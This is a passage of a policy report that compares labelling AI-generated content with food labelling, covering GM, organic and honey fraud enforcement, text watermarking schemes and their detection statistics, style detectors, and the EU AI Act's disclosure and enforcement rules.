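In Germany, Pawelczyk and colleagues found no such difference. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" each reduced perceived authenticity by about 0.27 standard deviations. This may be because they asked whether the event in the picture had really happened, and learning that AI generated the picture nearly answers that question. Readers should find it easier to distinguish the two labels on text, because an AI-written report can describe a real event accurately.

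Harm wording, such as "may mislead", suits a fight against misinformation better, but somebody has to check each item before applying it. An accurate AI-written storm warning, for example, can truthfully be labelled "AI-generated" but not "may mislead". Harm wording would be false most of the time if it were used on all AI content, so a labelling rule that applied it accurately would become a fact-checking programme.

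A more informative process label might avoid some of these problems. Helberger, Miotto and Cools reviewed the research for the EU's AI Office in *Understanding AI transparency* (2026). They say that a plain "AI-generated" label often leads people to assume that AI did everything, and they recommend explaining whether AI generated or only edited the content and what editorial standards applied.

However, it is difficult to describe fairly how people and AI share work. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, showed 32 people four ways of explaining how a journalist and an AI system had worked together on an article. A text notice explained this least well. A timeline organised by who did what made AI's part seem larger in articles that were mainly human work, while one organised by task drew attention to the human part in articles that were mainly AI work. Together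 with the finding that detailed disclosures reduced newspaper subscriptions, this suggests that publishers should test a fuller label before assuming it will reassure readers.

### Do platforms behave like supermarkets?

Social media platforms have so far been more tolerant of AI content than European supermarkets were of GM food. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined the rules of 40 platforms in 2025. According to a summary by Rijsbosch and colleagues, about two-thirds of the platforms had explicit rules on AI content and 18 labelled it. Some also limited how much creators could earn from it.

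When platforms tagged content as synthetic media in the moderation decisions they report to the EU, they mostly restricted its visibility and seldom labelled it, according to an analysis by Sekwenz that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite. This resembles a shop moving a product to the bottom shelf, but platforms may have restricted the content because it was deceptive, not because AI made it. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the deepfakes that experts identified still reached a median of 160,000 views.

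A platform has less reason than a supermarket to remove a labelled product. It has almost unlimited space, other people supply the content for free, and a video that receives 7% fewer likes still earns money from advertising. It can also hide AI content from only the users who object to it, whereas a supermarket had to change its biscuits for everyone to satisfy a minority. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found that some platforms already use personalised recommendations to control how much AI content appears in people's feeds.

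Platforms could still show labelled work to fewer people without deciding to. If a recommendation system promotes posts that attract many likes, a label that reduces likes by a few percent also reduces the number of people who see the post, which reduces likes again. The fall measured on TikTok may include some of this effect.

Newspapers, book publishers and advertisers are more like the supermarkets, because they choose a limited number of works and sell them under their own names. If a withdrawal like the one in food happens, it should start with them, though the platform studies do not test this.

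### Which expectations from food hold up?

The expectation that labels have small average effects has held up well. The 4% fall in perceived accuracy and the 7% to 8% fall in likes are much closer to the effects of calorie counts than to what companies opposing GM labels predicted. The wording of labels has mattered, as it did with food. Labelling some images has also made unlabelled ones seem more trustworthy, though the evidence that this happens with text is weak.

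The response to Vermont's GM food labels is a poor guide to how AI labels affect belief. Shoppers there did not become more hostile to GM food after the labels arrived, whereas readers rate the same article as less accurate when they learn that AI wrote it. Shoppers can taste whether labelled soup is as good as before, but readers can't check most of the facts in a news report, so they use what they know about the author as evidence. If they think AI makes more errors than reporters do, it is reasonable for them to rate every AI article as less accurate, much as used-car buyers who couldn't judge quality offered only the price of an average car. This still penalises publishers whose AI articles are accurate, and a generic label gives them no way to show that their articles are better.

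The food research also suggested that surveys would exaggerate how much labels change real behaviour. The evidence on engagement so far points the other way, since surveys often found no change while TikTok creators lost likes. These studies used different content and audiences, so they can't settle the question. Researchers could settle it by testing the same posts, with and without labels, in both a survey and a live feed.

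It is also unclear whether AI labels matter most to people who already dislike the technology, as GM labels do. Gallegos and colleagues did not measure that dislike, but found that older people moved about three points less towards a policy when the message was labelled as coming from AI rather than a human. Party, education and experience with AI made no clear difference to the label's effect.

In most of the experiments, people saw one label or a few dozen and researchers measured their reactions within minutes, so the results can't show whether people stop noticing labels after seeing thousands. There is also little evidence on sales. An online shop for games, music or art could compare purchases before and after it introduced an AI label, as researchers did with cereal in Vermont. China's mandate covers far more kinds of content than TikTok's rule, including text, but it applied across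 the whole country at once. A study of it would need a comparison group, such as creators who publish the same work on platforms inside and outside China.

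## How are food labels enforced when no test of the product can settle the matter?

In the experiments on AI labels, the researchers applied the labels, so they knew which ones were true. Outside an experiment, somebody has to check whether a label is true. Food inspectors can sometimes test the product, but when a label describes how the food was made, they mostly have to check the producer instead.

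### Nutrition facts: a test exists, but few people run it

Laboratories can measure the vitamins in food, but when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, according to Shen and colleagues, who draw on the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. Some of these errors were probably innocent, since vitamins break down in storage and vary between batches. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both later gave up random sampling. The FDA has other tools, such as warning letters, but from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of label claims.

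Shen and colleagues write about laws that make AI developers describe their training data, not about labels on AI content. Their warning applies to both, because the FDA struggled for lack of inspectors and money, and a regulator of AI labels could easily face the same shortage.

Competitors can do some of the checking. US federal law lets a company sue a rival over a false food label, though consumers can't. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice. Shen and colleagues count this as a success, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 only that POM could sue, and a jury sided with Coca-Cola two years later. POM knew how little pomegranate juice was in the drink, but a newspaper that suspects a rival of publishing unlabelled AI articles has no comparable figure to take to court.

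### Oil that carries no trace of the crop

Soybeans are easy to test for genetic modification because the inserted gene is in their DNA, but refining removes nearly all of the DNA from the oil. European and American regulators reached opposite decisions on whether oil from genetically modified soybeans needs a label.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003) requires the labelling, and a companion law, *Regulation (EC) No 1830/2003* (2003), provides the means of checking it. The second law covers food "produced from" genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which it defines as food derived from GMOs but not containing them, such as oil from a genetically modified crop.

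The law relies on traceability, meaning records that follow a product through its supply chain. An importer of GM soybeans must tell the buyer in writing that they are genetically modified and give the code assigned to that GMO. Whoever crushes the beans must tell the next buyer in writing that the oil comes from GMOs, and so on down to the company that bottles it. Each business must keep this information, and the names of those it bought from and sold to, for five years. Traces of up to 0.9% are exempt if they are accidental or technically unavoidable.

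An inspector who suspects that an unlabelled bottle of oil should have a label can therefore follow the paperwork back from the bottler to the refiner, the crusher and the importer. Inspectors use these records in place of a test of the finished oil, but member states can also sample the beans before they are crushed, and testing those samples can show that the records are false.

If the first seller leaves out the notice, every later record will be wrong, even if everyone else is honest. When the European Commission (2008) reviewed the system, some member states described products not properly labelled at the start of the chain and GMOs whose origin they could not prove. One reported that businesses often didn't know they had to keep documents for five years and that only a few did. These are governments' impressions from the system's early years, not measured compliance rates.

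### "Not detectable" is not "not there"

American rules instead tied labelling to whether modified genetic material could be detected. The federal law that overrode Vermont's in 2016 required a label on "bioengineered" food, which it defined as food that contains modified genetic material. The Department of Agriculture's 2018 rules added that food does not contain such material if nobody can detect it. The exemption covered corn and soy oils, according to the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group that challenged it in court.

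Even this exemption depended heavily on records. A manufacturer could qualify by documenting that its ingredients came from non-bioengineered crops, by testing the food, or by proving that its refining process made modified material undetectable. Once it had validated the process, it didn't have to test later batches unless it changed the process significantly.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected the exemption in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* in October 2025. The judges gave "contain" its ordinary meaning and held that whether a substance is present is separate from whether a particular method can detect it. The department had argued that the law never requires certainty, so a company could sufficiently prove that its oil contained no modified material by showing that none was detectable. The court replied that the department had acknowledged in its own rules that an insufficiently sensitive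 test would miss material that was present. The rules also let a refiner keep using a validated process after a better test was invented.

The campaigners won only part of what they wanted. They had asked for a label on all highly refined food made from GM crops, but the Ninth Circuit pointed out that the statute lets the department set the minimum amount of bioengineered material that triggers a label. The department could set it at the lowest amount a test can detect. A new rule might therefore exempt much of the same oil, because it contains too little modified material to count instead of because it contains none.

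The department has not yet replaced the exemption. Both sides agreed that it should end on 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Timeline for Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standards* (2026), though the department wanted another year for separate provisions on QR codes and text messages. Neeley (2026), in *GMO Labeling Rule Must Change by 2028*, reported in August that the department has until 1 January 2028 to rewrite the rule. The law firm Keller and Heckman expects the department to take a new approach to highly refined foods, and warns that some products now exempt could need labels.

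American inspectors will have limited powers whatever the new rule covers. The statute prohibits only a "knowing" failure to disclose. Officials may audit a company's records, but they may not recall food because its label is missing.

An AI rule on the American model would require a label only on text with detectable signs of AI. Publishers would have a reason to run each article through a second program until the signs disappeared, much as refining removes DNA from oil. The EU's AI Act avoids this by making the label depend on how the text was made. But it includes only part of the system that supports the GM label. Providers must mark their output, yet Article 50 doesn't require a freelance writer to tell a newspaper in writing which paragraphs came from a language model.

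### Where Europe gave up the shopper's label

Newer techniques can edit a plant's own genes without adding any from an unrelated species, sometimes producing a change that could have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) cites a 2023 report by Europe's GMO laboratories, which concluded that no analytical method can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with an identical DNA sequence. This problem is harder than the one with soybean oil because it exists before the crop is processed. Even if inspectors traced flour back to the field where the wheat grew, testing that wheat could not show whether it had been edited in this way.

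The new regulation divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding, and the regulation limits the size and number of their genetic changes. It exempts these plants from GMO law, so food made from them needs no GMO label, as GMP+ International's *New EU regulation on new genomic techniques adopted* confirms for the feed trade. Plants designed to tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides don't qualify for category 1. All other edited plants belong to category 2 and keep the GMO label. The exemption will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the European Commission applies the existing GMO rules to both categories and to food made from them.

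The EU still requires some process labels it can't test for. Soybean oil keeps its label, and so does food from category 2 plants, even when the developer can't supply a test that fully identifies the plant. Legislators exempted category 1 plants mainly because they considered them equivalent to conventional plants, with comparable risks, though difficulty of enforcement was a further argument.

Category 1 plants must still be disclosed further up the supply chain. Seed sold to farmers must carry a label, and a public database will list each approved plant and the technique used to make it. Organic farmers need this information because the regulation bans category 1 plants from organic production for now. Laboratory tests cannot detect a breach of that ban if the plant is identical to a conventional one, so enforcement depends on the seed labels, the database and the inspections that organic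 farms already undergo. Accidental or unavoidable traces will not count as a violation.

A similar rule for AI would require writers, agencies and software companies to tell a publisher when they supplied machine-written text, but would let the publisher decide what to tell readers. A magazine that promised human writing could then keep its promise. Other magazines would not have to tell their readers anything, so the rule would fail if its aim was to inform readers' choices.

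### Real certificates, false products

A label that depends on paperwork can be abused, as happened with organic grain, which looks the same as ordinary grain but often sells for about twice the price. Randy Constant, a farmer in Missouri, sold more than $142 million of grain as organic between 2010 and 2017, and most of it was not. He had a real certificate for his organic fields, but he used it to sell far more grain than those fields could grow. In 2019, a federal judge sentenced him to more than ten years in prison.

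Imports had a similar weakness. Peter Whoriskey reported in the Washington Post in 2017 that 36 million pounds of soybeans had left Ukraine as an ordinary crop, passed through Turkey and arrived in California as organic. The organic label added more than $4 million to their value.

Tests can expose some of these frauds but can't show that grain is organic. Pesticide residue or modified DNA is strong evidence against the claim, but a clean sample may come from a conventional field that nobody had sprayed recently. Similarly, a writer who forgets to delete a chatbot's offer to "make this more concise" reveals that they used one, but an article without such mistakes could have come from a person or a machine.

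The Department of Agriculture responded with its Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which businesses have had to follow since March 2024. Many brokers and traders who had worked without certification now need it, and every organic shipment from abroad needs an import certificate. Certifiers must make unannounced visits to at least 5% of the businesses they certify each year. They also have to trace products along the supply chain and check whether quantities add up.

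The quantity check is called a mass balance. Suppose a farm has 500 organic acres that yield 40 bushels of soybeans each, or 20,000 bushels. If it sold 60,000 bushels as organic, at least 40,000 came from somewhere else. A dishonest farmer will show the inspector invoices for only 20,000 bushels, so the inspector also needs the buyers' records. This is why it matters that brokers must now be part of the system. Nobody knows how much organic grain was fraudulent before the rule, so its effect will be difficult to measure.

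Producers who add sugar syrup to honey change their methods to evade laboratory tests. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that 147 of 320 samples of imported honey, or 46%, were suspicious because they showed signs of added syrup. An earlier EU survey had found 14%. Part of the increase may reflect better methods of detection, and a suspicious result is not proof of fraud. But producers had also switched to syrups made from rice, wheat and sugar beet, because older tests were good at finding syrup made from maize or sugar cane. If AI labels were enforced with a test, people trying to avoid the label would probably adapt in the same way.

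Certification can fail even when testing is simple. For its 2010 report *Energy Star Program*, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four companies and submitted 20 fake products for Energy Star, the government's energy-efficiency label. The programme certified 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock and an "air cleaner" pictured as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. A real appliance's electricity use is easy to measure, but the programme had relied largely on what manufacturers reported. From 2011 it required tests by recognised laboratories and approval by independent certifiers.

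A "human-written" seal that an organisation awards on the basis of a signed declaration would be as weak as Energy Star was in 2010. It would also be harder to fix, because the government could have appliances tested in a laboratory, while an organisation that certifies writers has no comparable test for text.

### What could replace the test for text?

These cases suggest four substitutes for testing the product: supply-chain records, producer inspections, outside certification, and reports from insiders or competitors. Each would require different things from the people and companies that produce text.

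| Substitute | Writer | Publisher | AI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Keeps drafts and tells buyers in writing about any AI use | Keeps those notices and a note of who reviewed each text | Keeps logs of what its system wrote and for which account |
| Inspection | Shows drafts and editing history | Opens its publishing software and AI bills to inspectors | Lets inspectors compare a published text with its logs |
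| Certification | Accepts spot checks of how a piece was written | Pays an auditor to trace a sample of articles | Has an independent laboratory test its marks |
| Reports | Reports clients who ask for AI use to be hidden | Protects staff who report missing labels | Gives outsiders a way to report missing marks |

The provider's log is the nearest equivalent to the soybeans at the port, because it records the text at the one point where nobody can doubt that a machine wrote it. An inspector could in principle search the log for sentences from a suspicious article, but the log would also contain the private conversations of millions of people who had published nothing. If AI law copied the rule for GM food, providers would have to keep those conversations for five years. Somebody who runs a freely available model on their own computer leaves no log with a provider.

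Light editing would also defeat a simple search. Shen and colleagues describe the same difficulty in inspecting AI training data for copied work, where a search for exact strings of words misses paraphrases and translations. Oil can be traced to its beans however much it is refined, because the crusher and refiner each have to record what they bought. A writer who copies a paragraph from a chatbot and rewrites it creates no such record.

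A mass balance would work for some publishers. Suppose a website employs three writers who can each produce five short articles a day. They could write 75 in a five-day week, so if the site publishes 1,000 that week without buying any from outside, an inspector can reasonably ask where the other 925 came from. This check would catch the largest producers of machine-written text if they claimed to use human writers. It wouldn't catch a site with the same staff that published 60 articles a week and had a model write half of them.

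The calculation also works only when it starts from human inputs. A tonne of soybeans yields a fairly predictable amount of oil, so an inspector can compare a crusher's purchases with its sales. An AI subscription can yield almost any amount of text, and an office may have bought one to summarise meetings, so the bill is weak evidence of how much of the office's writing came from AI.

Inspecting a writer is much harder than inspecting a factory, because a writer can hide the use of AI by closing a browser window, while a factory can't hide a tanker of GM oil when an inspector arrives. Saved drafts are better evidence, though a writer could fake them by slowly retyping an AI-generated article and adding a few corrections. Inspectors who read a journalist's drafts might also learn the names of confidential sources, which is a serious harm to risk just to check an AI label.

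Publishers that use AI on a large scale leave more evidence. They connect a model to their publishing software, write instructions for it and tell employees how to use it. An inspector who found an automatic feed from a language model to a news site would not need to test any of the articles. The same inspection could check whether the publisher qualifies for the EU's exemption for text that a human has reviewed. If the records showed one editor approving 400 articles in an hour, the editor would have spent at most nine seconds on each, on average.

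Certification would suit work whose publisher can afford an audit, such as a novel. The auditor would have an incentive to be lenient, because the publisher could hire a different one next year. Organic farmers likewise choose and pay their certifiers, which is partly why the government supervises those certifiers.

Insiders may be the best source of evidence. Shen and colleagues expect some checks on training data to depend on complaints from data workers and suppliers who know that a company's account is false. In a newsroom, a sub-editor knows which articles came from a model, and a freelancer who lost work to one has a reason to complain. An inspector could use complaints to choose which of thousands of publishers to visit, which would be far cheaper than choosing at random.

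A website run by one person has no sub-editor, no auditor and perhaps no supplier except an AI company. If the owner denies using AI, the only evidence outside the owner's control is the AI company's log, if one exists, and any signs of AI use left in the text.

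## Can AI-generated text be identified reliably enough to enforce a label?

Software can identify long, unedited passages of AI text with few errors, but it is less accurate on short or edited passages. Even a correct result doesn't prove that a publisher broke a labelling rule, because the rules leave out a lot of AI text. An investigator who has only the text can look for a watermark the AI company added or judge the writing style. If the company kept records of its system's output, the investigator may also be able to search them.

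### Why text is harder to mark than a picture

A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million colour values, and software can hide a signal by altering many of them slightly. A 150-word news item has only about 200 tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model produces one at a time. Readers see every token, and the preceding text fully determines some of them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work. The word after "Principia" has to be "Mathematica", so it can't hold any part of a signal.

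OpenAI says that images made with ChatGPT have both signed metadata and a watermark, so if a website strips out one, the other may survive. Text loses its metadata when it is copied, so the EU's code of practice accepts a single mark for free-form text but expects two for most other content, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Routine editing also weakens the signal more in text than in images. Cropping a photograph leaves the remaining pixels unchanged, but a sub-editor who tightens an article may change every sentence, and each replaced word removes some of the signal.

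### How a watermark gets into the words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes one way to watermark AI-generated text. Before the model picks each token, as Adobe Experience League explains, the software splits the possible tokens pseudo-randomly into a green list and a red list. The split depends on the preceding text and a secret key. The software then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. If "grey" and "overcast" would fit a sentence equally well and only "grey" is green, the model will choose "grey" more often. The lists change from token to token, so the text doesn't keep favouring the same words.

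Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, about half the tokens in a human text should be green by chance. The detector measures how far a text departs from this with the score

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and g is the share expected by chance. The top line is the number of extra green tokens, and the bottom line is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The table shows the result when g is 0.5 and 60% of the tokens are green.

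| Tokens | Words (approx.) | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z | Chance that a human text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 25 | 30 | 1.4 | 1 in 13 |
| 200 | 150 | 100 | 120 | 2.8 | 1 in 400 |
| 400 | 300 | 200 | 240 | 4.0 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 500 | 600 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion |

The proportion of green tokens is the same in every row, but longer texts give stronger evidence. Quadrupling the length doubles the z-score, because the number of extra green tokens quadruples while chance fluctuations only double. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested treating a text as watermarked if z is above 4. In this example, an average 400-token passage would only just reach that score, so the detector would miss about half of such passages. The calculation also treats tokens as independent of each other, which is less accurate for repetitive text.

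A green list makes the model use some words more often than it otherwise would. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, avoids this on average. Anthropic uses a version of it and compares it to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves still look random, but somebody who knows where in pi the players started can later check whether the moves match the digits. When Google DeepMind tested the watermark on users of its Gemini chatbot, ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers did not differ significantly.

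OpenAI announced its own watermarking method, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* on 5 October 2026. The Chinese newspaper article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) illustrates the method with a model that is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". With half of the possible keys, the probability of "warm" rises to 70%, and with the other half it falls to 30%. The average over all keys is still 50%, but someone who knows which key was used can detect the pattern over many words. Moving the probabilities further would make the watermark easier to detect but would reduce how much the model's answers can vary.

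### Who watermarks text now

樊 reports that Google already uses SynthID-Text in Gemini. Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit the watermark to Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists all its recent models and several older ones, though some older models may not apply the watermark reliably under every setting. The French company Mistral described its own watermark in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December 2026, the day the EU's transition period for existing systems ended.

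OpenAI has been more cautious. In October it said it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex within weeks, but only in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default.

Publishers that use AI on a large scale often build their own tools on another company's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an organisation that develops an AI system for its own use and runs it under its own name can itself count as a provider. A newspaper that builds a writing tool on OpenAI's model may therefore be responsible for marking the tool's output. If so, the company with the most reason to hide its use of AI also decides whether to turn on the watermark.

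### How often detectors find the watermark

OpenAI tested the textGrain watermark with the detector set to wrongly flag about 1% of unwatermarked texts. Rijo reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to write the same thing. Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The two companies' figures come from different tests, so they don't show which watermark is better.

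Editing makes watermarks much harder to detect. In one OpenAI test, the detector found the watermark in 92% of unedited 400-token passages, 66% when a tenth of the words had been changed, and 17% when a quarter had. A sub-editor could easily change that many words in a clumsy draft without trying to remove the watermark, so a missing watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

### The EU's rules for marking and detecting text

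The European Commission's code of practice exempts "very short text" from watermarking but requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. It acknowledges that the watermark may be less reliable at that length than in very long text. Based on the green-list arithmetic, the watermark in the example is detectable at 200 tokens but with a real chance of error, and it is close to useless at 50. Many social media posts, product reviews and news alerts are shorter than 200 tokens, so a company that follows the code can leave them unmarked.

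According to the Commission's guidelines, the law requires providers both to mark AI-generated content and to make a means of detection available to people who may encounter it. For text, however, the code lets providers restrict the detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because it may give the public misleading results. The restriction is supposed to end once better methods exist. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit access in this way, so an ordinary reader who suspects that an article is AI-generated can't check it for their watermarks.

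The code requires providers to demonstrate low error rates but sets no maximum, and it lets them use their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. Inspectors therefore have no equivalent of the 0.9% limit for GM traces when they decide whether detecting 80% of short AI-generated passages is good enough. The European Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, so a later version could add a limit.

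Each detector finds only its own company's watermark. An investigator who doesn't know which model produced an article has to try them all, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If ten detectors each flag 1% of human texts by mistake and their errors are independent, together they will flag nearly 10% of human texts. Companies that have signed the code must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. This will speed up the search, but it won't remove the extra false alarms unless the companies also use stricter thresholds.

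### Judging text by its style

Other detectors don't need a watermark, so they can work on text from any company's AI. Most are language models trained on examples of human and AI writing to tell the two apart.

Early detectors were poor. One that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught only 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by people taking an English test. On average, the detectors classified 61% of the essays as AI-generated. The detectors tended to flag predictable text, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple sentences.

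Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that the problem would get worse as models improved. They measured the difference between human and AI writing with the total variation distance, TV. This is the largest possible gap between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts that any test could flag. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. They then proved a limit on any detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one:

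AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. If TV is 0.5, AUROC can't exceed 0.875. A detector that may flag only 1% of human texts could then catch at most 51% of AI texts, because the gap between the two shares can't exceed TV. Catching 95% at that false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.94.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit becomes much less restrictive when the detector has more text. Suppose a habit of style appears in 50% of human sentences and 60% of AI sentences. One sentence is almost no evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote the text, but the habit's frequency across many independent sentences is strong evidence.

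| Sentences examined | TV (approx.) | Limit on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.999 |

Both arguments are correct. Detection is impossible only if AI writing is exactly like human writing, and a large enough sample will reveal any difference. But a publisher's 200-word article contains perhaps ten sentences, and they aren't independent, since one person or one model wrote them all on the same subject.

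Recent tests have been much more favourable than the early ones. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors and a free one on human and AI passages from several genres, such as news, reviews and novels. The best commercial detector, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text, even in passages of 50 words or fewer. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much more AI text. The free detector did far worse than the commercial ones, so a regulator's choice of software would matter a great deal.

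Some people can also identify AI-generated text. In a 2025 experiment by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, five people who often used language models for writing read 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. Such readers can also explain their judgments, which would help a regulator that has to justify a fine. But five readers can't check a website that publishes a thousand articles a day.

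In June 2026, however, the EU's expert-drafted code described forensic detection, which looks for AI text without relying on a mark, as "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements. This conflicts only partly with Jabarian and Imas, who showed that one product performed very well on a particular set of texts and models. The Act requires a provider's solution to keep working across many kinds of content and after people alter it, and rewriting generally weakens detectors. Detectors also have to be adapted to each new model's writing patterns, so a good result from 2025 doesn't guarantee a good one on the models of late 2026.

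### Searching the provider's records

A provider can check text against a log of what its model has generated, without relying on style. Searching the log for exact words misses edited text, but searching by meaning partly solves this. Krishna and colleagues (2023) built a database of 15 million AI-generated passages and searched it by meaning. They found 80% to 97% of passages that software had paraphrased, while wrongly matching 1% of human texts. A real provider's log would be far larger, which would make accidental matches more likely, especially for routine subjects such as football results.

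European policy has moved away from relying on logs. An earlier draft of the European Commission's code would have let providers use them where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable, such as for text. The final version makes logging optional and doesn't accept it as sufficient on its own. Providers that keep logs must let users control what is stored and for how long, and must delete the stored output once it has served its purpose. These rules protect confidential work, but they also let a publisher ensure that no log exists when an inspector asks for one, whereas an importer of GM soybeans must keep its records.

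A log can also cause human writing to be misidentified as AI-generated. If a journalist asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an article, the chatbot returns the whole article, and its log will contain nearly every sentence the journalist wrote. To detect this, the provider would have to compare the output with the journalist's input, but the code limits any logging to the output.

### Drafts that are partly human

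Under the guidelines, text that mixes human and AI material can still count as AI-generated for the marking rule. Correcting grammar and light polishing don't trigger the rule, but summarising a text does, as does rewriting that changes its style, structure and meaning. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on how much the AI changed, and someone who has only the final article can't compare it with the original.

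A watermark gives only a rough indication of AI use. Suppose a model wrote half of a 1,000-token article and a person wrote the rest. If 60% of the model's tokens and 50% of the person's are green, the article has 550 green tokens and scores 3.2, compared with 6.3 if the model had written all of it. A shorter article written entirely by the model could also score 3.2. Li Xiang, first author of the textGrain paper, told 樊 that a watermark is a lead for investigators and can't show how much of a text AI wrote.

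Anthropic also admits that its detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If Claude only proofreads a text, it may change too few words to leave a detectable watermark. Companies have still worried that text they only edited with AI would be marked. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases drafted by people could acquire an AI mark if staff used Claude to clean them up, translate them or format them.

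The European Commission lists AI-generated translations among the minor alterations that providers don't have to mark, but Claude's translations carry the watermark anyway because Claude generates every word. If a Portuguese reporter investigates and writes a story, and Claude translates it into English, a detector may correctly find that an AI produced the English words, but it would be wrong to conclude that AI did the reporting.

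Style detectors can now try to measure how heavily AI has edited a text. *EditLens* (Thai et al., 2025) describes a model that sorts texts into human, AI and mixed, with an F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, of 90%. These three classes fit how people write better than a yes-or-no answer does, but the "mixed" class still includes both an article with a few sentences polished by AI and one that a model mostly rewrote.

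### Models that anyone can run

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. Most text watermarks are added as the software picks each word. Anyone running a copy controls that software and can leave the watermark out. The provider also has no log of the text the copy generates. The AI Act's marking rule covers open-source systems, but a rule that binds the original developer has little effect on copies run by other people.

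The code encourages developers to build watermarking into their models so that companies using them don't have to add their own. This should help businesses that want to comply, but it does little to stop a publisher that wants to avoid a label, because that publisher can choose a model without a watermark. Even a perfect watermark on every commercial chatbot would mostly identify people who weren't trying to hide anything. Style detectors don't depend on the developer's cooperation, so they are often the only method available for unmarked models, but they may do worse on a model that its owner has trained to write in an unusual style.

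### How often is a flag right?

The probability that a flagged article is AI-generated depends on both the detector's error rates and how common AI text is among the articles checked. Suppose an inspector checks 10,000 articles with a detector that catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 20% of the articles are AI-generated, the detector correctly flags 1,900 of the 2,000 AI articles and wrongly flags 80 of the 8,000 human ones, so 96% of its flags are correct. If only 2% are AI-generated, it correctly flags 190 articles and wrongly flags 98, so only 66% of its flags are correct.

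| Detector | Flags that are right if 20% of texts are AI-generated | Flags that are right if 2% are |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 96% | 66% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | More than 99% | 95% |
| Catches 17%, wrongly flags 1% | 81% | 26% |

The last row uses the detection rate that OpenAI found after a quarter of the words had changed. The middle row shows why a low false positive rate matters more to an inspector than a high detection rate. A regulator doesn't need to catch every unlabelled article, but each false accusation harms a writer and gives other publishers grounds to dispute the method.

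A detector's flags become less reliable as more publishers comply with the labelling rule. An inspector is looking for AI text without a label, so only unlabelled articles matter. As compliance rises, less of that text is AI-generated, and a larger share of the flags are false. With the same software, the share of flags that are correct could fall from 96% at the start to 66% once the rule is working well.

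Checking a whole website gives better evidence than checking one article. If a site publishes 100 articles, the detector should flag about one if people wrote them all, and about 48 if a model wrote half. Random errors would be very unlikely to produce 48 flags, but the detector could repeatedly misclassify the work of a site's only reporter because of that reporter's style. The inspector could test this by running the detector on articles the reporter wrote before 2022, when chatbots that could write a convincing news story were not yet widely available.

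### What a fine would require

The AI Act doesn't specify how certain an authority must be before it fines a publisher. In an English civil case, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not, so a flag that is right 66% of the time would be enough if nothing else were known. A regulator that fined publishers on this basis would punish an innocent one about a third of the time. EU courts have applied the presumption of innocence to competition-law fines. They might well do the same for a fine of up to €15 million over a missing label, and 66% would then almost certainly be too low.

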